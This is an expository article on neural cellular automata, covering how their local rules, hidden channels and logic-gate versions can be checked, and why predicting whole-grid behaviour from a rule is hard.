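# Reading a Cellular Automaton's Local Rule and Predicting What the Whole Grid Will Do

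## What a neural cellular automaton is and what there is to check

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that update in steps. Each cell's next state is set by the same rule, applied to its own state and its neighbours' states. The mathematician John von Neumann defined the first cellular automata in the 1940s while trying to describe biological self-replication abstractly. Scientists have since used them to model traffic, forest fires, epidemics and tumours.

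A neural cellular automaton (NCA) is a more recent kind, in which the rule is a small neural network. Designers train the network instead of writing the rule by hand. Training adjusts the network's numbers until the grid does what they want, such as growing from a single cell into a picture of a lizard. Most current work on NCAs is about images, and much of it is about medical images. Lemke, Ihm and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata*, found 396 relevant publications up to August 2026.

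An NCA's rule is usually short. It often has a few thousand parameters, and Lemke and colleagues mention one design with 68. Every cell runs the same rule, so anyone with a copy can read everything that drives the grid, but they may still be unable to predict what the grid will do.

### The Game of Life

The British mathematician John Horton Conway devised the best-known cellular automaton, the Game of Life, in 1970. Each cell of a square grid is either live or dead and has eight neighbours. A cell is live at the next step if exactly three of its neighbours are live now, or if it is live now and exactly two of its neighbours are. Otherwise it is dead. All cells update at once.

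A cell and its eight neighbours each have two possible states, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible neighbourhoods. *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (Gilpin, 2020) treats the rule of Life as a function from nine bits to one. The full list of outputs, called the rule table, has 140 "live" entries and 372 "dead" ones, and a person can check them all in an afternoon.

The glider is hard to predict from the table. It is a pattern of five live cells in a three-by-three square: the middle cell of the top row, the right cell of the middle row, and all three cells of the bottom row. At the next step two of the five die, three survive and two new ones appear. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell further down and one cell to the right, and on an empty grid it keeps travelling this way indefinitely. This movement results from many cells applying the rule many times, and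 is not specified in the rule itself.

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Cellular Automata* (Rollier, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the local update rule φ from the global update rule Φ. The local rule takes one neighbourhood and returns the next state of one cell. Applying it to all cells at once gives the global rule, which takes a configuration (the states of all cells at one moment) and returns the next configuration. For Life, φ has 512 possible inputs, while Φ has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, on a grid of only ten by ten cells.

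Φ depends on the local rule, the treatment of the grid's edges, and the order in which cells update. On a finite grid, someone has to choose which neighbours the edge cells have. A common choice is to join opposite edges, so that the grid has no border. Rollier and colleagues point out that the treatment of the edges can significantly affect the dynamics.

Some rules can be predicted without running them. For example, a rule whose 512 entries are all "dead" empties every grid in one step. *Neural Cellular Automata Manifold* (2020) therefore makes too strong a claim when it states that it is impossible to predict what any given rule will do, so that people have to run it from many starting states and watch. Life, however, is hard to predict. Lemke and colleagues note that it is Turing complete, meaning that a suitable starting pattern can carry out any computation, and that its halting problem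 is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

Finding a rule that produces a chosen behaviour is a separate problem. Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *A New Kind of Network?*, count 2⁵¹² possible rule tables for the neighbourhood that Life uses. That is far too many to try one by one, which is the main reason to learn a rule instead of searching for one.

### One update of the standard NCA

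Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues introduced NCAs in their present form in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), where they trained a rule to grow small pictures from a single seed cell. Their design is still the usual starting point, and Masumori, Sato and Ikegami describe it step by step in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026).

The state of a cell is a list of 16 numbers, called channels. Four are visible: red, green, blue and alpha, which is the cell's opacity and also marks whether the cell counts as alive. The other 12 are hidden, meaning they never appear in the picture.

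An update begins with perception, in which three fixed filters pass over each of the 16 channels. The identity filter returns the cell's own value. The horizontal Sobel filter subtracts the values in the column to the left from those in the column to the right, with double weight on the middle row, to estimate how steeply the channel rises from left to right. The vertical Sobel filter does the same from top to bottom. Together, the filters produce 48 numbers per cell.

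Those 48 numbers enter a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. A second layer turns the 128 results into 16 changes, one for each channel. The cell adds these changes to its current values, which is why researchers call the update residual.

These sizes give the network 8,336 parameters. The first layer has 48 × 128 = 6,144 weights and 128 offsets, and the second has 128 × 16 = 2,048 weights and 16 offsets. Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of 'Game of Life'* (2025) reports that the rule of Life needs only 25 parameters when written as a neural network. The difference is partly because learning a task generally takes a larger network than performing it.

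Two masks complete the update. A random mask decides, separately for each cell and each step, whether the cell applies its change or keeps its old state. In the original design the chance of applying it is one half. The living mask then sets all 16 channels of a cell to zero unless some cell in its three-by-three neighbourhood has an alpha value above 0.1, both before and after the change. Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?*, write the complete step in a form equivalent to this:

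y = x + M · f(P(x))

x′ = A(x) · A(y) · y

Here x is the current configuration, P the three filters, f the trained network, M the random mask of zeros and ones, A the living mask and x′ the next configuration.

The living mask lets a cell's next state depend on cells two places away. Perception covers only immediate neighbours, but the mask's second check of alpha looks at neighbours that have just updated from their own neighbours. The mask also keeps the grid empty once every cell is dead.

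The random mask makes Φ a random function, which is harder to reason about than a fixed one. The mask may not be needed after training. Zuo and colleagues trained ten models with random updates and then switched the randomness off, and all ten kept their picture for 4,096 steps. Randomness mattered more during training. Only three of ten models trained without it passed a basic quality test, although four retraining runs at lower learning rates, covering two of the failed configurations, all succeeded.

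Researchers also change the design to suit the task. *NCPU* (2026), which trains NCAs to act as logic gates and adders, keeps the 16 channels and the 128 units but turns off the living mask because masking prevented training from converging. It also uses wider filters. A checker therefore needs to know both the weights and which version of the update is running.

### Training and the hidden channels

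Before training, the weights of the last layer are all zero, so the rule changes nothing. Masumori and colleagues ran the rule on a batch of eight starting grids for a random number of steps between 64 and 96, then computed the loss, which is the mean squared difference between the visible channels and the target image. Backpropagation through time works backwards through every step of the run to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and the optimiser adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. They repeated this procedure 10,000 times.

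Lemke and colleagues count a system as an NCA only if its training covers more than one update at a time. Gilpin, by contrast, trained networks to reproduce given rule tables, including that of Life, from examples of a single step. Each of the 512 possible neighbourhoods had a known correct output, and a network could learn them all. When an NCA is trained to grow a picture of a lizard, nobody specifies what a particular cell should do at step 30, and any sequence of intermediate configurations is acceptable if the final picture is right.

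Hidden channels make such sequences possible. If cells carried only colour and opacity, cells in the middle of two evenly green patches would have identical inputs and compute identical changes, even if one patch belonged to a finished tail and the other to a leg that still had to grow. Hidden channels let a cell store information about where it is or what has already happened, and pass it on to its neighbours. Mordvintsev told Quanta Magazine that without them, "it just doesn't work."

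The loss does not determine what the hidden channels mean, and Masumori and colleagues describe them as having no predefined semantics. Suppose we double every value in one hidden channel of a trained rule, halve the weights that read the channel, and double the weights and offset that write to it. The visible channels keep exactly the same values at every step, so the loss is unchanged. More generally, any invertible linear mixture of the 12 hidden channels, such as swapping two of them or reversing the sign of one, gives an equivalent rule if the seed and the weights change to match. Some recipes, including that of Zuo and colleagues, add a penalty for values that grow too large, which limits the size of the hidden values but does not determine their meaning.

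A person who looks at one hidden channel of a trained rule, say the seventh, has no reason to expect it to represent anything in particular. It may track the distance to an edge or hold parts of several signals, and the only way to find out is to investigate the trained rule.

### Three claims about a rule

A person who has to vouch for an NCA may want to establish any of three claims:

- the rule computes what we think it computes at each cell;
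- the grid reaches the target from the starts that we tested;
- the grid behaves well from every start, at every size and for all time.

The sections that follow begin with the local claim and work towards the universal one.

Checking the local claim for Life means checking 512 entries. An NCA has no comparable list, because a neighbourhood of nine cells with 16 channels each contains 144 continuous numbers. The checker needs a shorter description of the rule, such as a formula or an account of what each hidden channel does, and evidence that the description is accurate. Another option is to train a rule that is finite from the start, such as a network of logic gates. Verifying the local claim can still leave the grid's behaviour unknown, as the glider shows.

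Testing runs is more direct, and most published work does it, but a good result at one moment may not last. Mordvintsev and colleagues observed this in 2020 in models they trained only to grow a pattern. They wrote, "Some patterns explode, some decay". Others happened to be almost stable.

To measure the effect, Zuo and colleagues trained 30 models on pictures of a flower and a heart. The models had the same architecture and training budget, and only the starting states of the training runs varied. Ten "grow" models always started from the seed. Ten "persist" models started mostly from grids that earlier runs had produced, which trained them to keep a finished picture. Ten "regenerate" models started the same way, but with circular damage to half of each batch. All 30 passed the same test, an error below 0.02 after 96 steps.

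| Training | Median error at step 96 (flower / heart) | Median error at step 4,096 (flower / heart) | Still on target at step 4,096 | Damage repaired (flower / heart) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | 0.000066 / 0.000019 | 0.26 / 0.34 | 2 of 10 | −46% / −46% |
| Persist | 0.00011 / 0.000061 | 0.00065 / 0.000085 | 10 of 10 | −7% / +4% |
| Regenerate | 0.00043 / 0.00057 | 0.00070 / 0.0013 | 10 of 10 | +85% / +99% |

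The last column gives the average share of the damage that had disappeared 80 steps later. A negative figure means the damage had become worse.

The grow models had the lowest errors at step 96 and by far the highest at step 4,096, so ranking the 30 models by the short test would have put the least reliable group first. By step 4,096, the typical grow model was further from the flower than a blank grid, which has an error of about 0.06.

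A calculation from the weights did not reveal the difference either. Zuo and colleagues took each model's grid at step 96 and computed whether any small disturbance would grow over one further update. At least one would grow in all 30 models, including every model that went on to hold its picture.

Starting patterns that were never tested are a further problem. *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues, 2020) describes an NCA trained so that the cells of a handwritten digit agree on which digit they form. In the first version, all cells agreed on a label in 78% of test digits at step 80 but only 66% at step 200, because the cells' state values kept growing. A different loss and added noise raised the figure at step 200 to 88%. The improved rule still misread some ways of writing 1 and 9, often switching back and forth between two labels. When the researchers joined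 a 6 to a 9, the cells of the 6 settled on 4.

The universal claim covers grid size, and the rule's short reach settles that part only for cells far enough from the border. The rule is the same everywhere and information travels at most two cells per step, so a cell the border has not yet affected behaves as it would on any larger grid with the same surroundings. But the distance required grows with time, reaching 192 cells after 96 steps. Zuo and colleagues worked with grids 72 cells wide, and even on a grid 288 cells wide, no cell is that far from every edge. They therefore measured the effect of size directly, with one, four and sixteen seeds on grids 72, 144 and 288 cells wide. The median errors of the persist and regenerate models stayed at most one-thirtieth of the threshold. This is good evidence for those three sizes over 96 steps, but other sizes and longer runs need either more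 tests or an argument from the rule.

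## Finding out what the hidden channels do

Most research on NCAs judges a rule by its visible output. *Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels* (Guichard and Nichele, 2026) studies the hidden channels of a small rule that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28-pixel images. The rule has about 9,800 parameters and 16 channels per cell. Channel 0 holds the image. Channels 1 to 10 are the readout, one per digit, and the rule is trained to put a one in the correct digit's channel and zeros in the other nine. The remaining five channels, 11 to 15, are hidden, and there are few enough of them to examine individually.

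Plots and measurements show what the hidden channels contain, but a researcher has to disable a channel or copy it into another model to find out whether anything depends on its contents.

### Plotting the channels

Each channel is a grid of numbers, so a researcher can draw it as a picture at every step. When Guichard and Nichele did this for a handwritten 4, channel 12 seemed to mark the digit's edges and channel 14 the places where strokes meet. They then shrank the 4 to half its size, and the same features appeared in the same channels.

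Their explanation is that cells see only their neighbours, so the rule cannot memorise positions on the grid and has to learn general features. This can only be part of the reason, because a rule that grows a lizard is just as local, yet its cells acquire information about where they are. The tolerance for rescaling also has a limit. The NCA classified digits better than three other networks of the same size when the digits were at 75% or 50% of full size, but not at 25%.

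The channels' names are interpretations by whoever looks at the pictures. *MetaLearnNCA* (Guichard and Nichele, 2026) includes an atlas of 46 channels from a larger system, which learns to recognise new characters from a few examples without changing its weights. One NCA classifies the characters. A second NCA receives the classifier's errors and writes a "program" of 24 channels, which the classifier can read but not alter. The other 22 channels are the classifier's working memory. Guichard and Nichele labelled some of the program channels, for instance "spot attention" for channel 5 and negative shape matching for channel 21. The working channels looked chaotic to them, and they suggested only that these might represent some higher-order feature.

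Plots over time can be useful even when nobody knows what the channels mean. In *Self-classifying MNIST Digits*, such a plot showed that the first rule's state values kept growing because its updates stayed about the same size after the cells had agreed on a digit. With the improved loss, the updates shrank quickly as the cells neared agreement. *TextNCA* (2026) describes a similar check on an NCA that models language. The updates had not died out by the last trained step, so running the rule for longer could move the hidden values out of the range the output layer was trained on.

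### Measuring and comparing them

Guichard and Nichele measured how much a group of channels varies from place to place. For a group of K channels and a batch of N images on a grid of H × W cells, the mean spatial variance at step t is

V(t) = 1/(N·K) · Σᵢ Σ꜀ [ 1/(H·W) · Σₚ (xᵢ꜀ₚ(t) − μᵢ꜀(t))² ]

Here i runs over the images, c over the channels and p over the cells, and μ is the average of one channel over the whole grid. The variance of the hidden channels rose quickly and then levelled off. The variance of the readout channels stayed close to zero because all cells had nearly the same readout values. The researchers conclude that the hidden channels handle the complexity of the digit's shape, so the readout channels can converge on one label.

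The training target requires the readout variance to be low. The high hidden variance shows that cells in different places hold different values, but a blurred copy of the image would also have high variance. We therefore can't determine from the variance whether the rule uses those differences.

*Investigating dynamics of Neural Cellular Automata applied to image data* (2025), a Cambridge study, makes the stronger claim that hidden channels act as spatial memory. The claim covers NCAs trained on images of growing patterns and of reaction-diffusion systems, in which substances react while they spread. The study also reports that NCAs use their hidden channels to generalise to novel behaviour. To test spatial memory directly, one could find two cells with identical visible surroundings but different hidden values, swap the hidden values, and see whether the cells' later development swaps too.

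Cosine similarity compares two channels. The calculation treats each channel's map as a list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the magnitudes of both lists (a list's magnitude is the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The result is 1 for the same pattern, −1 for the same pattern with its sign reversed, and 0 for orthogonal patterns, whose products sum to zero. Five hidden channels form ten pairs, and Guichard and Nichele found that the average similarity over all pairs settled near zero. They infer that the NCA eliminates redundancy and that each channel has a specialised role.

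An average similarity near zero does not establish this. Suppose three channels hold one pattern, one of them with the sign reversed, and the other two hold a second pattern orthogonal to the first. The ten pairwise similarities are then two 1s, two −1s and six 0s, which average zero even though the five channels hold only two patterns. Even if every pair had a similarity of zero, two channels with different patterns could still contribute to the same calculation.

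### Disabling them

Ablation tests whether the rule depends on a channel. The researcher sets the channel to zero, or fills it with noise, and measures what stops working. Guichard and Nichele did not do this with their five channels, so the edge map in channel 12 could be a by-product that the readout doesn't use.

Guichard and Nichele tested MetaLearnNCA on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to one working channel at a time throughout the run. Accuracy was 98.0% without noise and stayed above 94% when the noise was added to most channels. Noise in the most sensitive channels, including 20, 22 and 26, lowered accuracy to between 92% and 94%. Setting any one of the 24 program channels to zero lowered accuracy from 97.0% by at most 3 points. These figures come from a single test seed.

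The researchers take this to mean that the program is redundant. If so, the labels in the atlas are less informative than they look, because the classifier depends little on any one labelled channel. But a small effect could mean either that a channel is unimportant or that it is important and has a backup, and only disabling several channels together can distinguish the two. With 24 channels, there are 276 pairs to try and almost 17 million possible subsets. Another weakness of the noise test is that noise of a fixed size disturbs a channel with small values much more than one with large values.

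Damage to one region of the program had a larger effect. A disc of noise across all 24 channels, covering about 6.4% of the grid, reduced accuracy from 98.0% to 93.4%, and two discs reduced it to 81.8%. Losing all channels in two small areas therefore reduced accuracy more than losing any single channel across the whole grid.

The same trained system can also produce different programs for the same task. Guichard and Nichele ran it twice on MNIST with different example digits and different random starts. The two runs scored 91.92% and 91.93% on 10,000 test digits. The starting values ranged from 0 to 1, but the resulting programs differed by 0.20 on average and by up to 1.2 in some places. An atlas drawn from one run is therefore only a sample of what these channels can look like.

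Ablating a hidden channel is most informative when it breaks one function and leaves the others intact. *NCPU* reports that, in NCAs trained to add binary numbers, removing some hidden channels mainly breaks the additions that need a carry.

### Copying them into another model

Guichard and Nichele also tested whether a second network could use the hidden values. They ran a trained "teacher" NCA on a digit, then copied its five hidden channels and the digit into a "student" NCA at the student's first step. The student had its own weights and trained on only 1 to 100 examples of each digit.

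In one version, the student received the teacher's values for the first 1,500 of 3,000 training rounds and trained without them for the rest. It reached 80% accuracy with between three and four examples per digit, a small improvement over the about four needed by an NCA that never had a teacher. Three other kinds of network of the same size needed 10 or 11 examples without a teacher.

In another version, the student received the teacher's values throughout training and testing and did far better than the other networks. This comparison favored the student, because a teacher trained on all of MNIST had already processed every test digit. So the researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that had seen only the digits 0 to 5. The student still learned to classify all ten digits well from few examples, and its accuracy on shrunken digits fell about as much as it had with the fully trained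 teacher.

A teacher that had never seen a 7 produced values that helped a student learn digits including 7. This is the study's best evidence that the hidden channels hold general features. It does not show that those features are edges and intersections, since the student received all five channels together. A teacher with random weights would be a useful control, because even arbitrary local filters can help a small classifier.

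The student also had to learn to read the teacher's channels, and it could have done so equally well if they had held the same information in another form. For instance, channel 12 could have held the sum of the edge map and the intersection map, and channel 14 the difference.

### Mixing the channels without changing the picture

Mixing the 12 hidden channels of a standard NCA by any invertible matrix gives such an equivalent form, and the update equation shows why. Let x be the state of the cells and let P₁, P₂ and P₃ be the three filters. W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the first-layer weights that read the filters, and b is that layer's list of offsets. U and c are the weights and offsets of the second layer. The network computes the change

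Δ = U · relu(W₁P₁x + W₂P₂x + W₃P₃x + b) + c

where relu replaces negative numbers with zero.

Let R be any invertible 12-by-12 matrix, and let S be the 16-by-16 matrix that applies R to a cell's hidden channels and leaves the visible ones unchanged. We want a second rule whose state is always Sx.

Each filter adds up one channel's values over the neighbourhood with fixed weights, and it uses the same weights for every channel. It therefore makes no difference whether we mix the channels before filtering or afterwards:

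Pₖ(Sx) = S(Pₖx)

If we replace each Wₖ with WₖS⁻¹, all 128 units receive the same inputs as before, since WₖS⁻¹ · S(Pₖx) = WₖPₖx, and so produce the same outputs. If we also replace U with SU and c with Sc, the change becomes SΔ, and the next state is Sx + SΔ = S(x + Δ), as required.

Both masks apply equally to all channels of a cell, and the living mask depends only on alpha, which S does not change. If the second rule starts from the seed Sx, its state is S times the first rule's state at every later step, and the two rules produce identical visible channels.

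R contains 144 numbers, and almost every choice of them makes R invertible. A trained rule therefore generally belongs to a 144-dimensional family of rules that all produce the same picture. Requiring the seed to have the same hidden values removes at most 12 of those dimensions. The classifier in MetaLearnNCA has a fourth filter, but it also treats all channels alike, so the derivation applies to the classifier's 22 working channels too.

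Suppose a rule has one visible channel, red, and two hidden channels, a and b. Its network has a single unit, which reads only the cell's own values and computes u = max(0, 3a − b). The rule adds 0.4u to red, 0.1u to a and −0.2u to b. In a cell with a = 2 and b = 1, u is 5, so red rises by 2, a becomes 2.5 and b becomes 0.

The automaton can instead store p = a + b and q = a − b. Because 3a − b = p + 2q, the new rule computes u = max(0, p + 2q). It adds 0.4u to red, −0.1u to p and 0.3u to q. The same cell starts with p = 3 and q = 1, so u is again 5 and red again rises by 2. Both p and q become 2.5, which corresponds to a = 2.5 and b = 0.

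Suppose also that a is 1 on the 40 edge cells of a digit, b is 1 on five other cells where strokes cross, and both are 0 elsewhere. Their cosine similarity is zero. A researcher would report an edge channel and a crossing channel. In the second rule, p is 1 on all 45 cells, while q is 1 on the edges and −1 at the crossings. The cosine similarity of p and q is (40 − 5)/45, or about 0.78, and neither channel has a simple label.

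Ablating a and p also gives different results. Setting a to zero removes the edges and leaves the crossings intact. Setting p to zero disturbs both, because at an edge cell the network then receives the equivalent of a = ½ and b = −½.

The table below separates findings that hold for every rule in such a family from findings that hold only for a particular trained rule.

| Finding | Holds for every equivalent rule? |
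|---|---|
| One particular channel maps the edges | No |
| Some weighted sum of the hidden channels maps the edges | Yes |
| Two hidden channels have a cosine similarity of zero | No |
| The hidden channels hold a certain number of linearly independent patterns | Yes |
| The hidden channels have a higher variance than the readout | No |
| The hidden channels differ from place to place | Yes |
| Disabling any one channel has little effect | No |
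| The hidden channels together contain what a student needs | Yes |

Cosine similarity does worst because, for any set of linearly independent maps on one grid, some R makes every similarity exactly zero and another brings them all close to 1. A value near zero is therefore not enough to show that channels have separate roles.

Finding a specialised channel by ablation is stronger evidence than failing to find one. If zeroing one channel breaks only the carries in an adder, then every equivalent rule has some combination of channels whose removal does the same. If zeroing each channel in turn breaks no particular function, an untested combination of channels may still be specialised. The MetaLearnNCA results don't rule this out.

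The 128 units in the middle of the network do not have this problem. R mixes the channels but not the units, so each unit has the same value in both rules, and disabling it has the same visible effect. A label such as "active at edges" is therefore safer on a unit than on a channel.

### What might favour one set of channels

Training can be more likely to produce one rule than another equivalent one. A penalty on squared weights is larger for some scalings of the channels than for others, but rotations don't change it because they leave the sum of squares unchanged. Clipping each channel to a range such as −1 to 1 does restrict rotations. In the example above, a and b could both lie within the range while p reached 2.

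The optimiser may matter too. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) studies the same question in transformers, the networks behind most language models. Each layer of a transformer reads and adds to a shared list of numbers, much as an NCA reads and updates its cells. The mixing argument also applies to this list, and implies that no single number in it should be special.

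In a transformer with 200 million parameters and a list of 1,280 numbers, a typical layer had extreme values at 20 to 60 positions in the list. Kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest, should be about 3 if the positions are arbitrary. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and rotating the list at random brought it down to almost exactly 3.

The researchers then trained models with fixed random rotations between the list and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the extreme values disappeared from the list, so the special positions were a side effect of training. The researchers mainly suspected the optimiser, Adam, but did not consider the question settled. Adam scales the step for each parameter separately, so it treats the existing coordinates differently from mixtures of them.

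Guichard and Nichele trained their NCAs with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the edge map in channel 12 may be more than a coincidence. Anyone with the trained rule could check by rotating the five hidden channels at random a few hundred times and counting how often a rotated channel looks as much like an edge map as channel 12 does. Kurtosis has to be interpreted carefully with so few channels, because its expected value for a random direction in n dimensions is 3n/(n + 2), which is 2.6 for 12 channels and 2.1 for five.

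Channels can be comparable between models that share a training history. In *On Growth and Form, and Function*, Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026) adapted one trained NCA to about 25,000 targets by adding a small weight change for each. A weight change that stretched one picture also stretched others when the NCAs producing them were all built on the same base. If two NCAs are trained separately from random weights, channel 7 in one need not correspond to channel 7 in the other.

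Designers can also assign roles to hidden channels in advance. In *EngramNCA*, Guichard, Reimers and colleagues (2025) made eight of the 12 hidden channels private, so that a cell can read its own values in them but not its neighbours'. They trained one NCA, which can change only the other channels, to grow a blue square, a green circle or a red triangle depending on a binary code written into the seed's private channels. Combining two codes produced a blend of the two shapes. A second NCA, which changes only the private channels, learned to spread and alter such codes until the parts formed a whole lizard.

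No equivalent rule of this design can mix private channels with public ones, because the two groups have different access to neighbours and different networks update them. The researchers also know what the seed's private channels mean because they chose the codes. However, keeping channels private can make the rule perform worse. When Guichard and colleagues trained a rule to grow a lizard, they saw no clear change with four channels hidden from the filters, but growth and repair were worse with eight or 12 hidden. They trained each version only once.

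Rounding the values restricts mixing most of all. *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) describes rules that preserve stored information, with one visible channel and several hidden ones. Each channel holds a real number during training, which the researchers afterwards round to +1 or −1. A matrix that turns every list of +1s and −1s into another such list can only reorder the channels and flip their signs. A channel in such a rule may therefore appear under a different number or with its sign reversed, but it cannot be blended with another.

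## Learning the rule as a circuit of logic gates

*Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues, 2025) uses cells that hold bits and replaces the NCA's neural network with a circuit of logic gates learned by gradient descent. The finished rule is a list of gates and wires, which a person can trace by hand and a program can check exactly. Rounding an NCA's channels to two values without replacing the network would not make the network easier to read.

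The method trains a circuit from the start rather than translating an existing NCA into gates, so it does not help someone who has a conventional NCA and wants to know what it computes.

### How gradient descent can learn gates

A gate with two inputs can receive four pairs of bits, and it returns 0 or 1 for each pair, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR and XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one input is 1. Two of the 16 always return the same bit, and another two return one of their inputs unchanged.

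*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues, 2022) showed how to train a large network of such gates. The gates are arranged in layers, and each gate receives two randomly chosen outputs of the previous layer. This wiring stays fixed, and training decides only which of the 16 types each gate is.

Gradient descent works by small adjustments, but a gate can't become slightly more like XOR. So during training the bits become numbers between 0 and 1, which Petersen and colleagues treat as probabilities. Each gate then returns the probability that its output would be 1 if its two inputs were independent:

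AND: ab

OR: a + b − ab

XOR: a + b − 2ab

If a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the XOR formula a + b − 2ab gives 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.36 = 0.74. Adding the probabilities of the two ways exactly one input can be 1 gives the same answer, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. When a and b are exactly 0 or 1, the formula agrees with the ordinary gate, so two 1s give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

The choice of gate becomes continuous too. Each gate stores 16 numbers, w₁ to w₁₆, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

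pᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ)

The gate's output is the average of all 16 continuous gates, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose a gate is 60% XOR, 30% OR and 10% AND. For the inputs 0.9 and 0.2, these three give 0.74, 0.92 and 0.18, so the output is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.18, or about 0.74. Gradient descent can now adjust each wᵢ according to its effect on the loss.

After training, each gate keeps only its most likely type. The gate in the example becomes a plain XOR, so its output for two 1s changes from 0.4 to 0. Petersen and colleagues found that most gates had settled on one type by the end of training, and that fixing the types changed accuracy on MNIST by less than 0.1%.

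### A local rule made of gates

Miotti and colleagues keep the two stages of the standard NCA, perception and update, but build both from gates. Several small circuits replace the Sobel filters. Each has layers of eight, four and two gates, and in some experiments a final layer of one. The researchers designed the wiring of these circuits to combine the central cell with its neighbours, rather than choosing it at random. Each circuit handles one channel at a time.

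A larger circuit then takes all the perception results, along with the cell's old state, and returns the new state. It outputs the new bits directly, with no residual step, because a bit can only stay the same or flip.

Once the gates are fixed, the local rule is an ordinary function from bits to bits, and it has a rule table like that of Life. With k bits per cell, a neighbourhood of nine cells holds 9k bits, so the table has 2⁹ᵏ entries. Miotti and colleagues trained four rules:

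| Target | Bits per cell | Entries in the rule table | Training grid | Steps | Active gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Life | 1 | 512 | 3×3 | 1 | 336 |
| Checkerboard | 8 | about 5 × 10²¹ | 16×16 | 20 | 22 |
| Lizard | 128 | about 10³⁴⁷ | 20×20 | 12 | 577 |
| Coloured grid | 64 | about 10¹⁷³ | 14×14 | 30 | 465 |

Active gates are those that do more than pass one input through. Only the first table is short enough to check entry by entry. For the other three rules, the circuit is the only complete description anyone could store.

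### The Game of Life

For Life, the training data consisted of all 512 possible neighbourhoods, each with its correct next state. The fixed circuit got every one right. Since the circuit has no other possible inputs, this proves the local claim for Life. Miotti and colleagues also ran the circuit on a larger grid and saw gliders, blocks and other familiar patterns, as they had to once all 512 entries were correct.

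Of the circuit's 3,199 available gates, 336 were active. Under Conway's rule, a cell is live at the next step if it has exactly three live neighbours, or two if it is already live. Someone who knows this rule can write a much smaller circuit.

A full adder is a group of five gates that adds three bits and returns the total as a ones bit and a twos bit. A half adder does the same for two bits with two gates. We can split the eight neighbours into groups of three, three and two, add up each group, and then add the three ones bits with another full adder. This takes 17 gates and leaves one ones bit and four twos bits. The number of live neighbours is two or three if exactly one of the four twos bits is 1, which takes seven gates to test. The cell will be live in the next step if that test succeeds and either the ones bit or the cell's current state is 1. Checking this takes two more gates, for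 a total of 26.

Every part of the 26-gate circuit has a purpose we can name. Miotti and colleagues drew a diagram of the learned 336-gate circuit but did not identify any part that counts neighbours, and there may not be one. We know exactly what the learned circuit computes, but if it had been trained on a rule that nobody had written down, it would be hard to work out a one-sentence statement of the rule from its gates.

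Most of the 26 gates do addition, which is awkward to build from Boolean operations. *A Framework Based on Graph Cellular Automata for Similarity Evaluation* (2025), which compares street networks, lists this difficulty among the method's limits and notes that the method mainly suits regular grids and values between 0 and 1.

### The checkerboard

The other three rules were trained from a target picture, as in a standard NCA. For the checkerboard, every cell started with eight random bits. The loss compared only the first bit with the target, and only after the 20th step. The other seven bits were hidden channels.

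The learned circuit had 22 active gates. Removing those with no connection to the output left five, few enough for a person to read the rule. Five gates with two inputs each can take in at most ten different bits, so a table of everything they compute has at most 1,024 rows.

Miotti and colleagues then tested how general the rule was. On a grid four times as wide and as high, run for four times as many steps, it again produced the checkerboard. When they disabled a large block of cells, the pattern formed around the block, and when they switched the cells back on, it spread into the gap. They also let only a random 60% of the cells update at each step. The rule still reached the target, although it had been trained with all cells updating together.

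A second circuit, trained with 60% updates, consistently made fewer errors than the first when both ran on a 64×64 grid and the researchers disabled a randomly chosen 10×10 region at each step. Miotti and colleagues suggest that it had learned to handle neighbours that are out of step with one another.

All this evidence comes from running the rule, not from analysing its five gates. A 16×16 grid with eight bits per cell has about 10⁶¹⁶ possible starting configurations, and any test can sample only a tiny fraction of them. The researchers observed that the pattern spreads from the bottom left to the top right, although nothing in the design favours a direction. This suggests a possible proof. If a cell's correct value depended only on cells below it and to its left, correctness would spread from the bottom-left corner, one cell after another, on a grid of any size. Someone could find out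 whether the five gates work this way by reading them.

### The lizard and the coloured grid

The lizard grows from a single seed in the centre of the grid. The circuit has to memorise more to produce the lizard's irregular outline than to produce a checkerboard, and it needed 577 active gates. The circuit also grew the lizard on a 40×40 grid, so it did not rely on the borders of the training grid.

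This rule has no random mask, so tests of it are more conclusive than tests of a standard NCA. One run from the seed shows exactly what the grid will do for as long as the run lasts. If the whole configuration ever repeats exactly, the grid will cycle through the same states from then on. A finite run can therefore prove that the lizard stays in place forever on a particular grid. Miotti and colleagues report that the lizard grows, but they don't report such a test.

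The coloured grid is a pattern of diagonal stripes. Three of each cell's 64 bits set red, green and blue, which allows eight colours. All cells start with every bit at zero, so only the border distinguishes one cell from another. If we joined opposite edges, at each step every cell would have the same neighbourhood and the whole grid would be a single colour, even with the same 465 active gates.

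Miotti and colleagues suggest that the number of gates adjusts to the complexity of the pattern. Four targets are little evidence for this, especially since each circuit started with a different number of gates. Some active gates may also do nothing, as was true of 17 of the 22 in the checkerboard rule.

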